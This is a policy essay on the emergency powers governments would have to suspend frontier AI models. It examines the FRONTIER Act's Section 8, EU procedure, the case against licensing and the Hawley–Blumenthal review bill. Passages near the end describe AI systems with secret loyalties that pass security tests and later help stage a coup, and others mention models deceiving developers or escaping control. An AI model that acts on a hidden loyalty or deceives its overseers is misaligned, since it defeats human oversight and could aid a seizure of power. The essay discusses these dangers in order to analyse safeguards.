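Deciding how much choice a developer should have is harder. Free choice lets it avoid an auditor who does what officials want, but also one who is merely strict. Suppose there are six licensed auditors and officials control two of them. Random assignment would give the developer one of those two a third of the time. If it could first strike out one name, and knew which auditors officials controlled, the chance would fall to a fifth. Allowing one strike seems a good compromise, because a developer with something to hide could strike out only one strict auditor.

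Developers and auditors both need a right of appeal. A developer should be able to ask a judge to cancel an extra assessment that serves no safety purpose, but after a serious incident, the assessment should go ahead while the case is pending. An auditor facing the loss of its licence should keep its existing clients until an independent judge has heard the case, unless there is good evidence of fraud or incompetence. Otherwise, an official could remove a developer's auditor in the middle of an assessment and leave the developer to find one the official preferred.

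## How can a statute limit emergency powers over AI models?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model before any judge had heard from the developer, regardless of what the developer's auditor concluded. This power is the "big stick" that the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as attached to a bill about visibility. The drafters tried to limit the suspension power with many safeguards that the export law behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic lacks.

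### What the secretary must show

Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary may suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which the Kill Switch bill might not cover.

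The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the disaster itself can be far off. If a model might help someone build a weapon within the next five years, that risk arguably exists today. A judge might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. Drafters could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm be likely to happen before the Act's ordinary powers could prevent it.

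A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, she must apply them and attach the results. But Section 8 doesn't require her to publish any, so she could avoid this requirement by publishing none. She must consult the under secretary for AI security but doesn't have to follow his advice.

The official can limit an order to certain users, uses or means of access, so she could switch off a model's help with hacking and leave the rest running. Every order must identify the conduct that creates the risk, the conditions for lifting the order and any repair that would remove the danger. These requirements make coercion harder. If an order is set to end once the developer fixes a named jailbreak, the official can't easily demand later that the chief executive also stop criticising the government.

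Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a developer from relaunching a dangerous model under a new name. It also keeps a repaired version off the market until the secretary accepts the repair.

### Notice and time limits

Every suspension starts with a provisional order, for which the secretary needs only a preliminary determination. She must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. She can skip all three if the danger is too imminent, but she must then explain why in writing and, promptly after issuing the order, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

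An official could use the notice itself to pressure a developer, by warning of a suspension, spending two weeks discussing possible fixes and never issuing an order. Section 8 requires the secretary to send Congress her orders but not her warnings, so outsiders might never learn what the developer had conceded. Requiring her to report warnings as well would add very little work.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary may not issue another on the same facts. This ban on repeat orders is weaker for AI than it would be for a bridge, because people keep finding new jailbreaks, and each one might count as a new fact.

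To continue the suspension, the secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days. She can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as she likes, if she makes a new finding each time. With one renewal, the suspension can last up to 225 days in total.

American experience with emergency declarations suggests that a renewal requirement is a weak check when the official who holds the power decides whether to renew it. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it every year more than four decades later. An AI law could let the secretary renew an order once and require a court's approval for any later renewal. By then, a judge would have had months to study the evidence.

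Congress could also put an end date on the power itself, which Section 8 doesn't do. Legislators would then have to examine how secretaries had used the power before renewing it. But Congress often renews laws late, and a disaster might come after the power had expired. Expiry dates on individual orders avoid that problem.

The secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets its conditions or the danger passes. She has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift an order, though she can quickly reject a repeated request that contains no new information.

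### Who finds out

Within three days of issuing an order, the secretary must send it to four congressional committees. If she gave no notice, she must send her explanation too. She must also report to the committees twice a year on all orders, hearings and lawsuits.

The public learns less, because the secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with secrets removed, but not provisional orders. She must therefore publish her reasons if she lifts a provisional order on day 44, but need not publish anything if she lets it lapse on day 45. Section 8 doesn't forbid the developer from publishing the order, but a developer that had made a private deal wouldn't want to.

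### The hearing and the court

A developer has ten days after receiving a provisional order to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. She must hand over all the information she relied on, and she bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define that phrase. In federal contracting, where officials use it when suspending a supplier, it means enough information for a reasonable belief, which is a low standard.

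The secretary also decides whether she has met it. She may appoint someone else to conduct the hearing, but that person can be one of her own staff. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), when it allowed a Wisconsin medical board to judge a doctor whom the board had investigated. But the board had not yet punished him. To reverse the decision, a secretary who has already shut down a famous product would have to admit within weeks that she was wrong, possibly after the president had praised her for the shutdown.

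The deadlines do put some pressure on her. If the developer has asked for a hearing, she can't issue a final order until she has decided the case, and if she delays beyond day 45 the suspension ends.

No court may review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. After that, the developer can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a timetable within ten days and may cancel the order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentioned review by this court in its summary of the bill but left out the bar on reviewing provisional orders.

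A developer can't safely challenge an order by ignoring it. Besides the daily fine of $10 million, anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to ten years in prison. The fine alone might not deter a big firm, since Anthropic would lose about $37 million a day by complying in the earlier illustration. But few executives would risk prison. If one did and was prosecuted, the court might have to review the order, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987) that prosecutors can't base a conviction on an administrative order if the defendant never had a meaningful chance to get it reviewed.

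### Replaying June 2026

Suppose Section 8 had been law on 12 June 2026, and the Commerce Department had served Anthropic with a provisional order that day instead of an export letter. Suppose also that Anthropic had immediately asked for a hearing and for the order to be lifted.

| Date | Day | What Section 8 would provide |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 0 | The order takes effect, and Anthropic makes both requests |
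| 15 June | 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 22 June | 10 | Last day on which Anthropic could have requested a hearing |
| 26 June | 14 | Deadline for answering the request to lift the order |
| 30 June | 18 | The suspension ends, as it really did |
| 12 July | 30 | Deadline for deciding the hearing |
| 19 July | 37 | The order lapses if the secretary decided on day 30 and issued no final order |

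The suspension would have ended 12 days before the hearing decision was due, and no court could have reviewed it in the meantime. If Anthropic had waited until day 10 to request a hearing, the decision might have come on day 40 and the order might have lasted the full 45 days.

American judges can work faster than that, as they did for Perkins Coie and for Anthropic in California. The delay under Section 8 comes from the statute.

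If the developer skips the hearing, it might get to court sooner, because the secretary could then issue a final order as early as day 11. But she could also delay the order, and the developer would have given up its only chance to see the evidence.

If the secretary never issued a final order, the court could not review the provisional one. An official could suspend a critic's model for 45 days, costing the firm $1.64 billion in sales by the earlier figures, and let the order lapse without publishing anything or facing a judge. Congress would know about the order, and a hostile committee could demand an explanation, but no committee can declare the order unlawful.

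Section 8 would still have given Anthropic a written description of the danger and of any repair that would end the suspension. But Anthropic might have lost the right to go straight to court with a constitutional claim, as it probably could have done against the export letter.

### Does the constitutional exception cover retaliation?

Section 8 lets courts hear a claim that the section itself, or the secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, violates the Constitution. On the most natural reading, this exception doesn't cover a retaliation claim, in which a developer accepts that the secretary may suspend dangerous models but alleges that she suspended this one to punish the developer for its speech.

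The wording resembles a distinction that the Supreme Court drew in *Axon v. FTC* (2023), and the drafters may have meant to copy it. Under that decision, companies can go straight to court to argue that an agency's structure is unconstitutional, but they normally have to wait until the agency's proceeding ends to bring ordinary objections to its decisions.

A developer's lawyers could reply that a retaliatory order does raise a question about the secretary's authority, because no official has authority to punish speech. They could also cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the CIA had dismissed an employee after he said he was gay. Congress had left dismissals to the agency's director, but the Court let the employee bring constitutional claims because it requires Congress to use very clear wording to bar such claims. Section 8's wording is fairly clear. The developer's argument would be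 strongest after an order had lapsed, because if the court refused to hear the claim then, no court would ever hear it.

The uncertainty is easy to remove. Congress could add to the exception any claim that a particular order violates the Constitution.

Once there is a final order, a judge can consider whether it was retaliation, because an order that punishes speech is "not in accordance with law". But the developer may lack evidence, because the information the secretary relied on, which she has to disclose, wouldn't include a phone call from the White House asking her to act. Elm, the invented developer whose model the regulator suspended after a call from the minister's office, would receive the test results but nothing about the call.

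### Using another law instead

An emergency procedure would not constrain officials if they could get the same result through export controls, so Section 8 contains an exclusivity clause. No federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model outside that procedure if the reason, "in whole or in substantial part", is imminent catastrophic risk. An action that breaks this rule is unenforceable, and the developer can sue immediately.

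The clause depends on the official's reason for acting, so she could try to avoid it by giving a different reason. She could restrict a model because foreign companies might copy it, or because a jailbreak might cause $200 million of damage, below the bill's $1 billion threshold. An official with weaker evidence of a catastrophe could then send an is-informed letter overnight, even though one with strong evidence would have to follow Section 8 and its safeguards.

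A developer could argue that the stated reason was false and that officials really feared a catastrophe. That is awkward for it to prove about its own product, and it undercuts a retaliation claim, in which the developer argues that officials did not really fear the model. American courts let a plaintiff argue both in the alternative, but a firm about to sell shares would be reluctant to argue that officials feared a catastrophe.

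Anthropic's Pentagon dispute would have fallen outside the clause altogether, because Hegseth never claimed that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe.

It would be better to define the clause by an action's effect. Any federal order that takes a frontier model off the general market for more than a few days could carry the same rights to reasons, evidence and a hearing, whichever statute officials used. An order that only stopped a developer from sending a model's weights to a foreign army wouldn't trigger these rights, because the model would stay available to everyone else. Officials would keep the export power but would no longer have an incentive to choose it to escape review.

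### The case for keeping judges out at first

The drafters would probably answer that officials should not have to consult a judge in the first days of a real emergency. She may have no technical training, and she would be relying on a hastily prepared file, parts of which officials must keep secret. Delaying a needed order would also be a worse mistake than issuing an unneeded one, since nobody can recall a model that has copied itself onto thousands of computers while its developer was in court.

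Some invented numbers illustrate the strength of this point. Suppose a judge reviews a hundred provisional orders after a week, 90 of them sound and ten pretextual. She rightly lifts six of the pretextual orders and wrongly lifts 5 percent of the sound ones. Each pretextual order she lifts saves its developer 38 days of lost sales, or about $1.4 billion at $37 million a day, for a total of $8.4 billion. But she also releases an average of 4.5 dangerous models. If each has a 5 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, the expected cost is $11.25 billion. That exceeds the savings, so on these numbers the drafters are right to bar her review.

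If the law lets a judge lift an order only when the evidence is plainly missing or the pretext is plain, she might catch four pretextual orders and wrongly lift 1 percent of the sound ones. That would save $5.6 billion and cost $2.25 billion. Lost sales overstate the damage to the public, since customers can use another model, but the sums leave out whatever officials could extort with an order that nobody can review. The example suggests early review can be worth having if the judge must leave doubtful orders in place.

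### Possible repairs

A statute can most easily limit emergency powers by letting a court review an order after it has lapsed. The model is already back in use by then, so a ruling that the order was unlawful can't endanger anyone. Officials are also less likely to invent reasons for an order if they know a judge will eventually read them.

Review within days would help more. Congress could let the Washington court hear a challenge to a provisional order within five days, which is how quickly mine operators can get a decision on temporary relief. The court would lift the order only in a clear case. It could often narrow the order instead, as in Elm's case.

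An outside panel would address the complaint that judges don't understand the technology. Aviation law has a similar arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate immediately, but the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. The suspension normally stays in force until the board rules, which protects the public in the meantime.

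After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members of a panel with the power to overrule the secretary. An advisory panel might keep more independence. Officials could draw its three members by lot from a standing list of engineers and retired judges, and the secretary would have to give Congress and the court written reasons for rejecting its opinion.

Compensation would change whether a developer resists. In the earlier example, resisting for 45 days cost $1.78 billion and conceding cost $1.5 billion. If the firm had a 70 percent chance of winning and receiving $500 million, its expected cost of resisting would fall to $1.43 billion, so it would resist. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 has a narrow version of this for ordinary products. An authority that suspends the sale of goods must compensate their owner if the goods broke no safety rule and the owner wasn't at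 fault.

Congress has just had a related argument over a building-permit bill, which the House passed and sent to the president on 1 December 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), it limits officials' power to revoke permits and lets applicants sue over discriminatory treatment, with substantial financial penalties. Environmental-law scholars objected in a letter to senators, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), that one section was a "taxpayer-funded windfall for developers". The objection would have force for AI too, since the public would be paying some of the world's richest companies while the official who abused her power paid nothing. Fear of a huge payout might also stop an honest secretary from acting on uncertain evidence.

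Congress should therefore limit compensation to orders that a court finds retaliatory or wholly unsupported, and should cap the amount. A frontier developer can fairly bear the cost of the government's honest mistake in an emergency. A start-up with four months of cash may need a quick loan more than damages two years later.

The permitting bill also restricts lawsuits. In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, Vladeck asks how much "effectively unreviewable authority" Congress should give the executive, and the same question applies to Section 8. A right to compensation for unlawful orders has no effect while no court can rule an order unlawful.

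### The European procedure

Under the EU AI Act, a developer can challenge a binding decision in court as soon as the European Commission makes it, but nothing in the Act makes a restriction expire.

The Commission is likely to restrict a model under Article 93 only after it has requested documents, consulted a board of national representatives and then evaluated the model. It can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawing or recalling a model, though these measures are much harsher. The Commission need only consider them necessary and appropriate, although EU law also requires any measure to be proportionate.

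Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that makers of ordinary products have under EU market-surveillance law. Officials must state the exact grounds for a decision and explain how to appeal it. They must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before deciding. In urgent cases they can act first, but must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

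The Commission must also send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so its review is fuller than the one American judges give an agency's order.

Early access to the EU courts may be of limited help, because a challenge doesn't suspend the decision. A company that wants temporary relief must generally show serious and irreparable harm. EU judges rarely accept lost income as irreparable, so a rich developer could wait a year or more for judgment with its model off the market.

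The Commission's confirmed actions so far are all requests for information, so nobody has yet tested Article 93 or the urgent exception to the right to be heard.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority used data-protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, without hearing the company first, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. Two weeks later the authority published conditions that included better privacy notices and age checks, and OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April. Publishing the conditions told OpenAI what it had to do to restore the service and let outsiders see that the demands concerned privacy. The episode also shows why an exclusivity clause is hard to write, since a privacy regulator's order led to the withdrawal of a leading model from a large market before the EU had any law on AI models.

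### The bill's revision

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In August, another House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee to work on the bill in September and for new language on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised that the full text would follow, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not published the text ten days later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Congress is unlikely to finish the bill before the new members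 take their seats on 3 January, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

The main change is that stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". This could matter for emergency powers, because neither version clearly stops a state from creating its own. The July text bars new state duties only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. A state could therefore let its attorney general suspend a model without any of Section 8's time limits.

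The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. These accounts describe no changes to emergency orders, so unless the full text differs, the secretary could still let a provisional order lapse without court review.

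## Would it be safer to have no licensing power at all?

Some critics would say that repairing Section 8 is the wrong goal, because a power that officials never receive needs no safeguards. Their argument has three premises: officials will sometimes abuse an approval power, safeguards fail when people most need them, and the harm from abuse exceeds the safety gained.

Few writers defend all three. Market liberals mostly doubt the safety benefit. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, argues that government vetting would harm competition and add little security. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, recommends light-touch rules.

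In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, June 2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that governments would need "extraordinary powers" to enforce a licensing system, and that licensing would leave a few large companies in control. Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, worries more about abuse. He wrote in *From oversight to coercion* (Miami Herald, June 2026) that safety regulations in authoritarian regimes "become tools to coerce compliance".

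### Will officials abuse the power?

Officials will almost certainly abuse a licensing power eventually. If each four-year presidency had a 15 percent chance of abusing it, the chance of at least one abuse in forty years would be about 80 percent. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* suggests that officials might punish AI products with unorthodox views, and Missouri's letters about chatbots' opinions of Trump make that easy to believe.

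Officials also abuse taxes and criminal law, yet few people propose abolishing either. A licensing power should be judged by how much abuse it would add to what officials can already do. In 2026 they committed a great deal of abuse without any AI licensing law. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, Gregory's main example, relied on procurement statutes.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed the June export letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework"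 for frontier models but declined to publish it.

A developer under this arrangement bears most of the burdens of licensing but has no published standard to meet. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, imagines a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The Center fears abuse at least as much as Americans for Prosperity does, but it still wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models and to require disclosure and court review whichever authority officials use.

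Trump has said that existing authorities give the government adequate tools, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A president who believes this loses little if Congress passes no new law.

Opponents of licensing have a good argument that having no such power would be safer. Judge Lin could easily strike down Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic because no statute authorised it. A licensing law would give the next official a statute to cite, and his order would look routine. He would probably keep the older powers as well.

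Supporters hope that a defined process would replace improvised orders. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, complained that the Commerce Department had resorted "awkwardly" to an export law, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). But officials would have little reason to follow a slower process unless the law closed the quicker routes, as the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause tries to do. Anyone who opposes licensing because it could be abused should want to narrow the older powers too, though this is hard because governments have sound reasons to control weapons exports and choose their suppliers.

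Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law. Amodei published this proposal on 10 June, two days before the export letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that he wanted compulsory testing and audits, with officials able to block or reverse a deployment if outside assessments found unacceptable risks. The export letter, by contrast, gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's statement, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*.

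Anthropic could benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and Axios expected critics to say so. This possible benefit is a reason to check who would have to comply, but it doesn't show that the June letter was a better procedure than the one Amodei proposed.

### Do safeguards fail when people most need them?

A leader who plans to abuse a power has a strong reason to first remove the people who could stop him. Protections against dismissal did not stop Trump from removing inspectors general and FTC commissioners.

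Other safeguards worked, at least partly. Perkins Coie got relief from a court within a day, and Anthropic defeated the boycott and one of the two designations against it. These cases suggest that safeguards limit the damage from abuse but don't prevent the abuse itself.

If a leader can defeat every court and legislature, denying him a licensing law won't protect anyone. Russia, for example, needed only tax law to break up Yukos. The lack of a licensing law protects a company most when the leader still obeys the law, and in that case courts can protect it too.

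Opponents of licensing can't assume that keeping the power out of the law now will keep it out later, because a legislature can create it in a panic. The Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. If an AI system caused a comparable disaster, Congress might grant a suspension power within weeks and leave out most of the safeguards.

Londono argues that if the Trump administration gives up its light-touch approach now, it will probably impose harsher rules each time a more powerful model arrives. Governments do find it easier to extend a power than to create one. But the administration restricted Anthropic's models ten days after promising not to introduce licensing, so its light-touch policy did not stop it from intervening.

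### Would the power make anyone safer?

Lyons objects to treating AI models like drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before sale. He argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, whereas a language model can respond to an almost unlimited range of requests. Developers can't predict all their own models' failures, so a government certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, also think that approval rules would work badly for frontier models if applied simplistically, partly because a regulator would have trouble defining the product.

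This is a strong objection to certifying models as safe, but a much weaker one to stopping a model that has failed a test. If testers get a model to plan an attack on a power grid, they have learned something important, even though a model that passed the same test might be dangerous in other ways.

Under a licensing system, an official can block a model by not acting on the application. To suspend a model already in use, he has to sign an order, and a good statute requires him to give evidence for it. The risk of abuse is therefore a stronger argument against a licensing power than against a power to suspend.

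Lyons would rely on developers' own caution, backed by lawsuits. He points out that Anthropic found the dangers of its Mythos model itself and at first shared the model only with selected companies so they could improve their defences. That was responsible, but other firms may not do the same, and Anthropic may not always do so. Gregory reports that the company scrapped the binding commitments in its main safety policy during its clash with the Pentagon. He also describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that keeps its safeguards loses government contracts to one that drops them.

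Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes relying on self-regulation alone as "somewhere between naïveté and hubris". The attack on Hugging Face supports that criticism, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent it and failed.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that licensing could contain dangerous models for long, because malicious developers would ignore it and training costs keep falling. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the best openly available language models, needed only 384 chips for 60 days, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They thought licensing would work for "at most" a few years before too many people could afford to build such models.

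In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also worries about falling costs, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of losing control of AI. He cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train today, then at the slower rate about 400 chips, roughly as many as Falcon used, would be enough in five years. At the faster rate, fewer than 30 would be enough in two years.

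Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide to use that ability. Once someone has released a dangerous model, other people can copy it and run it on a few chips, which he considers almost impossible to reverse. A government that waits for proof of danger may get it too late to act.

A few years could still be valuable. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was useful because it gave defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers got a similar model, and licensing could do the same on a larger scale. Licensing would also be easier to enforce against the few companies now at the frontier than against the many small developers Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind.

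However, Barnett's plan for restraint supports their warning about extraordinary powers. Governments would ban training above a computing threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research. They might also track researchers and interview them regularly. These powers would give an official many ways to intimidate a developer. For now, Barnett wants governments only to keep the option open through policies that cost relatively little. They could do that without yet letting any official suspend a model.

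Whether the harm exceeds the safety gained depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a suspension power cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points, an expected benefit of $1 billion a year. If it also creates a 10 percent yearly chance of a wrongful 45-day suspension costing $1.64 billion, the expected cost is $164 million a year and the power is worth having. But if it also raises the yearly chance that a leader destroys the country's democracy by 0.01 percentage points, and that loss is valued at $20 trillion, the expected cost rises by $2 billion a year and exceeds the benefit.

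### Could control of a developer help a leader seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how advanced AI could help someone seize a state. Leaders, even dictators, need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to run their governments, and these people sometimes refuse, as Nixon's tax commissioner did. If AI systems did the commissioner's job and followed the president's instructions, there would be no official to refuse.

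They describe three dangers. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass its security tests and later help to stage a coup. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons. All three require AI that surpasses top human experts in such fields, and the first two also require governments or armies to depend on the loyal systems.

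A licensing power is most likely to help a president gain exclusive access to powerful AI. He could keep a powerful model from the public on safety grounds while his own staff used it. He could also suspend or delay the models of every developer that refused to cooperate, until the army had only one supplier left. He might not need to formally expropriate a developer, though that would give him still more control.

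Developers' own limits on government use of their AI are a possible defence. Davidson and colleagues recommend that contracts with governments forbid help with a coup, and they think a leader couldn't unilaterally remove limits that the developer enforces technically. But this defence is fragile at present. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company couldn't enforce its limits technically, and officials threatened to override them.

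Leaving developers alone wouldn't solve the problem. Davidson and colleagues think developers' own executives are the people most likely to create secret loyalties in AI systems. A chief executive could instruct AI systems to build such loyalties into the next generation without any employee knowing, and outsiders would struggle to detect this without access to the models and training data. Their paper therefore recommends more government oversight of developers, with technical experts working for the legislature as well as the executive branch. It also advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

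These recommendations favour inspection by several bodies over control by one. An audit that Congress and an independent laboratory can read makes it harder for presidents and executives to plot in secret. A power to decide who may use the best model protects against a reckless company, but it could also tempt its holder to seize the model for their own use. The suspension of a dangerous model should therefore normally apply to the government too, except for safety testing.

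A leader might remove these protections too. Davidson and colleagues admit this, but they think he may not attempt a coup unless he sees a clear opportunity.

### What would the alternatives leave to officials?

Legislators can choose among several weaker powers.

| Approach | What officials decide | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Which late or false reports to punish | Nobody can stop a dangerous model |
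| Liability for damage | Little in private lawsuits; much in criminal cases | Payment comes after the disaster and may fall far short |
| Compulsory insurance | How much cover is enough, and who may sell it | Insurers can't price an unprecedented disaster |
| Hawley–Blumenthal review | What a developer must hand over before release | A model that fails its tests can still go on sale |
| Suspension on evidence | Whether the danger justifies an order | The order may come too late |
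| Approval before release | Whether and when any model goes on sale | Tests may miss the danger |

Disclosure gives officials the least leverage, and even opponents of licensing support it. Narayanan and Kapoor called for compulsory transparency reports in the same month as their essay against licensing. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends incident reports and outside audits because they let a government check companies' claims without hiring a large staff. But a reporting requirement can't block a model's release, and officials may still punish late filing only by firms they dislike.

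Liability moves most decisions to injured people and the courts. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Josh Hawley announced a plan in September 2026 to make companies pay for damage by AI agents they designed recklessly, and to make reckless users pay too. Lyons likes lawsuits because the industry learns from each case which designs cause harm. This works well for common accidents but badly for a one-time catastrophe. A company also can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $2 trillion in damage could pay at most a quarter of it, so the threat of lawsuits would give it too little reason to be careful.

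The criminal part of Hawley's plan gives officials far more discretion. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to create "reasonable safeguards". Every frontier developer knows its agents are capable of crimes, so prosecutors could choose whom to pursue.

Compulsory insurance would bring in a private company that loses money if it ignores danger. American nuclear operators already have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. But if a developer can't operate without cover, anyone who can pressure insurers into refusing it can shut the developer down. New York's insurance regulator allegedly put similar pressure on Lloyd's over its business with gun groups. Insurers would also have no past AI catastrophes to help them set prices, and might refuse to cover the worst risks.

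### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Hawley and a Democratic senator, Richard Blumenthal, have also proposed a government review of models before release. Their U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Energy would test them for dangers such as deceiving their developers, escaping control or helping an enemy make weapons. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that deployed a model without doing so would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

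The bill gives the energy secretary no power to reject a model that performs badly. The blog Chemical Facility Security News nevertheless called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme in October 2025 and expected it to grow into active regulation. That seems right, because the secretary could delay a launch by repeatedly asking for more material. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and doesn't define when a developer has done enough to count as taking part.

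The bill would require the department to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. Those options could include nationalisation, but Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* is therefore wrong to claim that the bill would let the department nationalise the technology.

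The more immediate danger is that one department could collect the weights of every leading American model. This would help with serious testing, but it would also give thieves a single target and be an obvious resource for a president who wanted exclusive access. Testing on the developer's premises would avoid most of that risk. The bill does have two good restraints. Congress must approve any change to the definition of the systems it covers, and the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

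In September 2026 the sponsors pressed for a vote, telling Senate leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court.

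The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Officials would have far less opportunity for abuse if they had to persuade a judge before blocking a release than if they could block it first and wait for the company to sue. Even the version requiring a judge's approval might not become law, because Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules.
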